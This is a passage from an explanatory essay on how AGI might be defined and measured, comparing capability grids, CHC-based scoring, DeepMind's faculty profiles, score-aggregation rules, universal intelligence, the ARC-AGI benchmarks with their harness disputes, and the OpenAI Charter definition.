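The grid helps with arguments about whether AGI has arrived, because different uses of the term often correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues match Emerging AGI to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already exists, and Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher, to the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

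One weakness of the grid is that it has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees. Their scale runs from G.0 (no ability) through G.1 (a single task), G.2 (a group of related tasks), G.3 (several domains) and G.4 (most human cognitive domains) to G.5 (all of them). They put the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, while the grid would class both as narrow.

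This scale captures a real difference, but it is still too coarse to show much of the progress that people argue about. For example, it puts ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet together at G.3. We also need an agreed list of domains to tell whether a system has moved from "several domains" to "most". Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a matter of degree, so the two columns simplify their own idea.

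Readers can also misread the grid because chatbots appear in it twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, mentions only the narrow rating and reports that Morris and colleagues said current systems had not reached any level of AGI.

Levels of AGI's biggest gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks to include, whether any should be compulsory, and how many a system must pass (a very high percentage, they thought, but probably not all). Their ratings are therefore informed guesses, and at least one doesn't follow their own rule. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but Expert should mean the 90th percentile of people who can draw.

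### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list of tasks. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence that the paper uses. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and as proficient at mental tasks as a well-educated adult.

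The theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), grew out of about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, so psychologists infer that both draw on a shared ability. CHC theory places dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top.

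Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities worth 10 points each and divided those points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation. One test of adaptation is to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

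| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

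GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, including vision and hearing. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not take in images or sound. GPT-5's only zero was for storing new long-term memories, such as yesterday's conversation or a grocery list. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts), which count under memory retrieval. On speed, both could read, write and do simple sums quickly, but earned nothing on the seven other speed tests, such as reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

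The total score can hide a major weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be seriously impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also warn about "capability contortions", where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a chatbot can seem to remember a project because someone has pasted the project's entire history into its input, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task builds up weeks of material.

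These scores come from people who grade the systems by hand on tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues specify, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on a fixed set of questions. But graders can reach different totals, as the team accepts, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. In August 2026 the project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the often-quoted 57% is the score of a 2025 system, GPT-5.

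A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and a calculus problem. Most graduates would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, rather than anyone with a college degree. By that standard, most people would score below the mark for AGI, although few would doubt that they have general intelligence.

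### DeepMind's ten faculties

In their framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
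- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never had access to them, and an independent body should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answer. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. They report ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and don't combine them into a total score.

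Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no sample includes the full range of human ability. They don't say which profile would make a system an AGI.

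Most people would fail the standard of being above the median on all ten faculties, because only half of people are above the median on any one faculty, and they are not the same half each time. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would meet the standard. The true share would be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Nobody can yet apply the whole framework, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the tests for four of the ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so the answers may be in systems' training data. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to build the missing evaluations. The profiles in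 the paper are of hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real system since.

Leaving out a total also doesn't remove the problem of combining scores, because a single percentile for memory still has to summarize many memory tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do this, suggesting either adding the results together or using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates someone's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly.

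### Which people should we compare with?

The same performance can look ordinary or exceptional depending on the human baseline, the group of people whose results set the standard. Suppose one adult in ten can read music, and an AI system reads it as well as the median person who can. Levels of AGI compares the system only with adults who can read music, which puts it at the 50th percentile and just inside the Competent level. Compared with all adults, it is at the 95th percentile, because it beats the nine in ten who can't read music and half of the rest.

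Burnell and colleagues chose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. They wanted to include a wide range of people but also test knowledge and skills that usually develop in adulthood and through formal education. Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with a description of an educated adult instead of a measured sample. This takes much less work, but nobody can check how real people would score.

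These baselines suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether a system can replace a translator needs to compare it with translators, as in Levels of AGI. A broad sample of people is better for finding out whether the system lacks an ability that most people have.

### How the rule for combining scores changes the verdict

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticizes the way Hendrycks and colleagues add up their scores. An ordinary average allows a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so he uses a family of averages, called generalized means, in which weaknesses can count for more. If the scores in *n* domains are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

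*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for each score *s*. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. A weak domain therefore lowers the overall score more when *p* is lower.

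Suppose system A scores 0.6 in all ten domains, while system B scores 0.7 in eight and 0.2 in the other two. For B, the arithmetic mean is (8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.60. The geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.7⁸ × 0.2², which is about 0.54. The harmonic mean is 10 / (8/0.7 + 2/0.2), or about 0.47.

| Rule | System A | System B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
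| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.54 | A leads |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | A leads |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.20 | A leads |
| Number of domains at 0.65 or above | 0 | 8 | B leads |

After a small improvement in one system, which system ranks higher can depend on the mean used. If B's eight good scores rise from 0.70 to 0.75, its arithmetic mean rises to 0.64, above A's, but its geometric mean is still only about 0.58, below A's.

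The last row of the table works like Levels of AGI, which requires a certain standard on most tasks and so allows a few bad failures. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead proposes that an agent reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. The agent's score for a family is its *worst* result on any group of tests in that family. With a threshold of 0.5 and one group of tests per family, A would pass and B would fail.

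Fourati recalculated the scores from *A Definition of AGI*, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the published 57%. He also proposed a summary score, the average of *M*ₚ over all *p* from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's summary score | 7% | 24% |

The same system, GPT-5, is more than halfway to AGI by the first measure and less than a quarter of the way by the last. The geometric mean of 16% deserves little weight because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so he replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score. If he had used a thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31%. The summary score is much less sensitive to this choice.

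Fourati also imagines a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for long-term memory storage. This would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Some of that jump may be justified, since a system that remembers even a little is much more useful than one that remembers nothing. But a jump that large makes sense only if GPT-5's zero means it completely lacks the ability. Because people grade the scale by hand in whole points, a zero may only mean that the system wasn't good enough to earn the first point.

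Fourati supports his summary score by comparing it with results on other tests. GPT-5's score is 24%, which is closer than 58% to the results of about 18% and 10% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4's score is 7%, close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak support, because it covers only two models and percentages on different tests have no common unit. The match would have been different if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

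The strict rules would also give the wrong result for some people. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would lower the arithmetic mean by 10 points but reduce the geometric mean to zero. It would be absurd to conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A good rule would therefore penalize a system only for lacking abilities that general intelligence requires, and nobody has shown which abilities those are.

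### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10 points to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the total depends on how one divides the mind into domains. Memory takes up three of their ten domains. If we merge those three into one and weight the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 65%. If we instead merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain of school learning, the total falls to 47%.

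Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks in every domain also scores 100% under any weights and any of Fourati's means. The weights therefore don't affect what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by AGI, only how far from it a system seems to be. The scores are mostly of interest as a measure of that distance, though, and because it depends on the weights, GPT-5's score of 57% shouldn't be taken to mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

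### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A short test can reveal a broad ability in people because their abilities tend to go together. If someone can repeat a long list of digits backwards, they can probably also keep track of complicated instructions. The same inference fails for a simple computer program, which can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Morris and colleagues warn that tests from psychology may not be valid for machines, and say researchers should check this before using them. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. That combination would be very unusual in a person, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do.

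Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they test many narrow abilities separately and usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, in case a system has memorized the answers. Burnell and colleagues propose hidden tasks in varied formats, which would also help with memorization.

These precautions make it harder to cheat, but they don't show that the ten domains are the right way to group a machine's abilities. To show that, researchers would need to test many AI systems and see whether the scores cluster as they do in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which various abilities of AI systems improve with more training computation. But that could mean only that larger models are better at most things, which wouldn't confirm the human grouping.

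Tools raise a related problem. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the result measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. They would give the human sample the same tools. They admit that a model's intelligence then seems to depend on its *harness*, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

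This could change how GPT-5 is judged on memory, the domain in which it did worst. Suppose a chatbot saves notes in a database and uses them to answer questions about last week's conversation. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give it credit, since they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, however it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the database another contortion, since they argue that retrieving facts from a store is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning requires. Testing whether the chatbot gets better at a job over several weeks would be fairer than deciding in advance whether the database counts as memory, because the test would show whether the notes do what memory does for a person.

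### Are human abilities the right template?

An AI system might be very capable without resembling a human mind. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and they note that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly. Speed, for example, fits awkwardly into a profile of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains, as in human intelligence testing, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection.

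The main argument for the human template is that people are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. The template is also practical, since much of the work people want AI to do was designed for humans. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do. Their reasons are plausible. For example, they argue that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects. But they say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

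A profile of human abilities is suitable for judging whether a machine has the same range of abilities as a person, but much less suitable for judging how useful or dangerous the machine is. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score for that purpose. They separately define AI that could create a pandemic pathogen or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and say that such systems could arrive before AGI.

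## Can AGI be measured as the ability to learn new tasks?

A profile of human abilities records what a system can already do. Developers could raise every score in it by training the system on one ability after another, and the system might still fail at a task they hadn't anticipated. The 2007 definition of AGI required the ability to learn to solve new problems. Researchers have since tried to measure that ability in two main ways. One is a formula that covers every possible environment but can't be calculated. The other is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that anyone can play.

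### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a sum over all environments μ:

*Υ*(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

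π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far. An environment μ is a program that takes each action and returns an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, from guessing coin tosses to running a city. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.

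*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million. The falling weights keep the sum over infinitely many environments finite. Legg and Hutter justified them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. A preference for simple explanations doesn't obviously determine how much success in a simple environment should count.

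The formula needs no human baseline, no list of abilities and no weights chosen by a committee, but nobody can evaluate it because no program can compute *K*. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to run every shorter program and check whether it does the same thing. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. If we have a 40-bit program, *K* is at most 40. We might later find a 35-bit program, but in general we can't prove that nothing shorter works.

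Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to get around this problem by sampling. They generated random programs in a small programming language, ran learning agents in the resulting environments and averaged the rewards. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so their environments automatically get more weight in the average. This gives a usable test, but someone must first choose the programming language.

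The choice of language, or reference machine, matters a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula. Theorists can often ignore this choice, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits to any program. But the formula puts those bits in an exponent, so a ten-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. In language 1 the maze takes 3 bits and the card game takes 5, while in language 2 the maze takes 5 and the card game takes 3.

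| | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score in language 1 | Score in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.125 |

Agent A is more intelligent in the first language and agent B in the second, although neither has changed.

Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, even one that repeats a single action forever, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They chose a machine whose shortest program, by a wide margin, describes a world that carries on normally while the agent keeps to its usual behavior and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. Conversely, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, gets the top score on one machine but can get almost nothing on another. They concluded that the measure is subjective.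 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines an agent's intelligence only relative to a choice of weights.

No ordinary programming language contains such a trap, but somebody has to decide which languages are ordinary enough, and this is the problem of choosing weights again. Legg and Hutter's formula is formal, but it doesn't meet their other two aims of being objective and being a practical test.

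### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over some range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Very roughly, a system's intelligence on a task is

skill reached × how far the task differs from what came before ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

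averaged over all the tasks in the range. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Deep Blue does badly, because its designers supplied most of its knowledge of chess. Chollet's point is that anyone with enough data or enough expert help can buy skill at a particular task, so skill alone tells us little about intelligence.

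*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning alone, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, Chollet's full definition cannot be computed exactly, because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of programs. Unlike them, he published a test along with his definition. The test is designed to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly equal so that differences in score reflect learning, but it does not calculate the formula.

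Each puzzle in the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and simple notions of shape. One of the sample rules that Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists is to remove everything except the largest structure. A puzzle using that rule might look like this:

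| | Shapes in the first grid, left to right | Shapes in the second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue (6 cells), red (2 cells) | Blue |
| Example 2 | Green (5 cells), blue (3 cells) | Green |
| Example 3 | Red (1 cell), yellow (4 cells) | Yellow |
| Test | Red (3 cells), blue (2 cells), green (7 cells) | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "keep the blue shape", "keep the shape on the left" or "keep the largest shape". The second example rules out colour and the third rules out position, so the rule must be to keep the largest shape. The answer is a grid with only the green shape, in its original place, and every cell has to be right. The next puzzle uses a different rule, so memorizing this one doesn't help.

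### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run competitions on the test and develop its successors. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the first two versions of the test and introduces the third.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
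| Task | Infer a rule from a few examples | The same, with several interacting rules | Learn and win a game without instructions |
| People | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 300 seconds per puzzle; people solved them all | At least 2 of 10 testers finished each game |
| Early machine score | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) |
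| Score of GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, with OpenAI's own memory features |

The GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's results table.

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. Language models grew much larger in that time, but size alone did little to raise scores, because each puzzle needed a rule that was not in the training data. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85%, which no team had reached in the 2024 or 2025 competitions, and the winner scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

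The foundation does not think all of this progress came from better learning. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, until little in the real test is new. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's standard numbers for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

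Researchers at Cognizant trained a tiny model only on ARC data, which took about four hours on one chip, including the test. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The result shows how much specialized training can achieve. It supports Aguilera Briones's worry that ARC measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle, which is much the same reason chess failed as a proxy for general intelligence.

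ARC-AGI-3 changes the format to make this harder. It consists of 135 simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan. The foundation published only 25 of the games, and it made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

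### How ARC-AGI-3 scores people and machines

The score depends on whether the system wins and how many actions it takes. For each level, evaluators divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a typical game with five levels, they are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the game's score. The total score is the average over all games.

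The score therefore isn't the percentage of games solved. A system that matches people on the first three levels of every game and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes every game but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone solved each game, though as many as eight in ten people may have failed at some of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at release was the second-best of the ten players. By April the foundation had switched to roughly the median among people who completed the level, which is easier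 to match but still excludes everyone who did not complete it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models compare well, but the figure is plausible because of how the foundation chose the games. A score of 100% represents a competent player who finishes everything, not an average member of the public.

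### What should a model be allowed to remember?

At release, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, without tools or special software. It had found that expert help could inflate a model's scores without making the model more general. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

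In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official setup had handicapped its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The model generates private reasoning before each move, and the setup discarded that reasoning after the move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

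According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses containing knowledge of the test were not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. The headline's comparison is unsound because Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 30.2% on hidden games, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize foundation tested it in two ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.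 Astra played the 55 "semi-private" games, which outsiders can't see, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

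OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", citing the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fairer comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in a couple of months.

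TNW concludes from the table that the scaffolding did more than the reasoning. Astra with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" beat Astra with maximum reasoning and no adapter by 34 points. But the adapter contains no strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its own work, much as a person playing a game remembers what they were trying to do a minute ago, so it isn't the task-specific help the foundation originally objected to. The 99.9% score is therefore a better measure of how well Astra can learn these games, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

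The gap between scores with the Standard harness and scores with the adapter has persisted. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, the best Standard score was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter.

### Is Astra an efficient learner?

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from machines even after machines could win the games, and it acknowledged that this was wrong. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. Astra's notes help explain its efficiency, because it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next.

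But the score counts only actions that change the game, so a model can evaluate thousands of possibilities between moves without lowering its score. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they finished. The difference would be far greater if we counted only the cost of the electricity a brain needs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also finds cost differences of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

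The more serious omission is experience before the test. Chollet's definition divides skill by everything the system already had to work with, which for Astra includes all its training. If that training included millions of similar games, Astra's success would be weaker evidence of learning than the score suggests. The hidden games reduce this problem somewhat, because their designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and the others in the set. But ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't establish how much related practice the model had, so ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra learns these games in few moves but not how much preparation that took.

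### A target that moves by design

ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change in what leading models can do, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance, whereas the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

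Chollet proposed a different criterion in December 2024, when he reported o3's results on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each version of ARC-AGI is an attempt to find such tasks. The foundation acknowledges that the gap it measures is "definitionally a moving target".

The foundation is changing the sample of tasks but not the criterion, so it isn't moving the goalposts, even if it seems to admit to doing so. The timing also counts in its favour, because it decided the old test was inadequate before machines had mastered it. It showed an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) set out the plans for it when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 stood at 24%.

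The main weakness of Chollet's criterion is that it can show that AGI hasn't arrived but not that it has. One task that most people find easy and the best AI fails is enough to rule AGI out. If designers can't find such a task, there may not be one, or they may not have looked hard enough. McCarthy's test for a well-defined problem has the opposite limitation, since it can always confirm a right answer but may never reject a wrong one. A time limit would make Chollet's criterion more usable. For example, the test could be whether a large public prize for such a task goes unclaimed for a year.

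Changing the tasks also makes the scores poor measures of the distance to AGI. Designers look for puzzles that defeat current systems, so a new version starts with low scores almost by design. The rise from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September shows that a gap the designers considered important closed quickly, but not that AI covered most of the distance to AGI in six months. Chollet had said in April that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

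Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test whether systems can create new ideas. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger also describe its theme as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said future tests might also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

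These themes could change the criterion as well as the tasks. Most people can work out which shape to keep in a coloured grid, but few can produce an original idea on demand, and hardly anyone can improve an AI system. If ordinary people find ARC-AGI-4 hard, then by Chollet's rule a low machine score will not show whether AGI has arrived. The foundation could avoid this by asking for small inventions, such as a new game with simple rules, and checking that untrained people can manage them, as it did with the earlier versions.

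## Can AGI be defined by the work a system does or the money it earns?

A system that learns new games quickly may still be unable to do anybody's job. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast when somebody will meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which is difficult because nearly every word in the definition is open to interpretation.

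### What the Charter leaves open

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the choice can change whether a system counts as AGI. For example, an economy might have 60 cleaners, carers and builders who earn $30,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $80,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the others covers 64% of the wages but only 40% of the jobs, so it is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

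The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a system without a body would have to outperform people at nearly everything else to make up for the cooking, nursing and building it can't do. People who discuss AGI often restrict the definition to work at a computer, which is an easier standard.

"Outperform" could mean better, faster, cheaper or more reliable. A program that drafts a contract in four minutes is much faster than a lawyer, but a law firm may not want it if one in twenty of its contracts contains an invented clause.

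The Charter also doesn't say how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* restated the definition using "automated systems" instead. Software that sends invoices after a manager sets the amounts is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

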